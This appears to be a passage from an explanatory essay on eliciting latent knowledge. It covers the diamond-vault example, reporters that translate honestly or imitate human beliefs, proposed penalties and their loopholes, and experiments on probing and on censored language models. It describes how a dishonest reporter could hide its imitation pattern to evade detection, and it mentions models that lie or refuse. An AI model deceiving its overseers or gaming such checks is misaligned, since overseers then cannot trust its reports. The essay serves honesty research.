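The predictor has to compute much of what happens in the vault before it can predict the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing reporters for using results from late in the predictor's computation. A direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber will take the diamond. A human simulator may need later results to determine whether the footage will contain a clue, such as a fake screen that eventually tears.

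Sometimes, however, the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what will happen. Suppose a skilled robber has tampered with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor may not yet have worked out whether the theft will succeed, but it is already clear that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter that learned to answer based on what people will believe would say "yes" too early.

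Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Christiano and colleagues imagine an action that seems harmless to people but often disables the camera. After this action, the predictor gives a 49 percent chance of tampering and a 1 percent chance that the vault stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People who see the diamond consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely.

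A human simulator would therefore report tampering in about 25 percent of cases and a successful defense in another 25 percent, but almost never both. Two independent events with these frequencies would occur together in about 6 percent of cases. The direct translator would treat the events as independent, so developers could penalize the simulator for reporting both too rarely.

A dishonest reporter could hide the pattern by changing its answers. This would require identifying where people's expectations are wrong, but it might not require the whole predictor. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human model, a third model only twice the size of the human model might reveal enough of these errors with little computation.

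The Alignment Research Center discusses another proposal, which is to penalize the reporter if its internal activity helps another network predict people. Such help would be a sign that the reporter contains a human model. But the reporter could contain a scrambled human model that answers the training questions and is very hard to use for anything else. If imitating people is much simpler than answering honestly, even a scrambled imitator might be simpler than a direct translator.

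Developers might also train a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors. Honesty may be the shortest option for a simple predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update. Suppose each update to the direct translator takes 500 bits, while switching to imitation takes 1,000. Updating would take fewer bits at every step, even though 20 updates add up to 10,000. The approach could fail if the predictor adopted an entirely new way of representing the world, such as tracking gliders instead of cells in the Game of Life. The direct translator would then need a large addition all at once, and the reporter might answer honestly about some of what the predictor knows while imitating people about the rest.

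Other contest entries would train the AI on answers from increasingly careful evaluators and label each answer with the evaluator's level. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, giving the model a range of oversight levels during training in the hope that developers can later ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had warned that a model might instead learn how the real evaluators at each level behave. The model's answers might then be unreliable for a level that no real evaluator could reach.

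### Recent theory and experiments

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result applies even when translation is easy, because they assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. A shorter translation would therefore not be enough if the training method did not favor some optimally performing systems over others.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable AI with enough information answers honestly if and only if its answers are true. In that case, rewarding true answers is the same as rewarding honest ones wherever evaluators can check the answers.

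Some evidence suggests that language models contain information that their answers don't reveal. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who showed that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. It also cites Burns and colleagues (2022), who found, without using labeled answers, directions in a model's internal activity related to whether a statement is true.

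Such a direction could make an honest reporter short. Storing a direction in a layer that produces 8,192 numbers takes about 131,000 bits at 16 bits per number, while a separate human model with 100 million weights would take about 360 million bits by the earlier estimate. But a direction that separates true statements from false ones on familiar subjects might represent what people believe instead of what the AI has worked out. A reporter that used it could fail on the vault's camera footage just as a human simulator would.

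*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests ways of getting honest answers from censored language models, including versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. The methods include changing the prompt, training the model to be honest, and *steering*, which alters its internal activity while it answers. The researchers measure how many relevant facts a model mentions and how often it lies or refuses to answer.

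Censored subjects make a useful test because the researchers already know the facts and can check the answers. But a model that imitated a person who knew those facts would also answer correctly, so success would not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.
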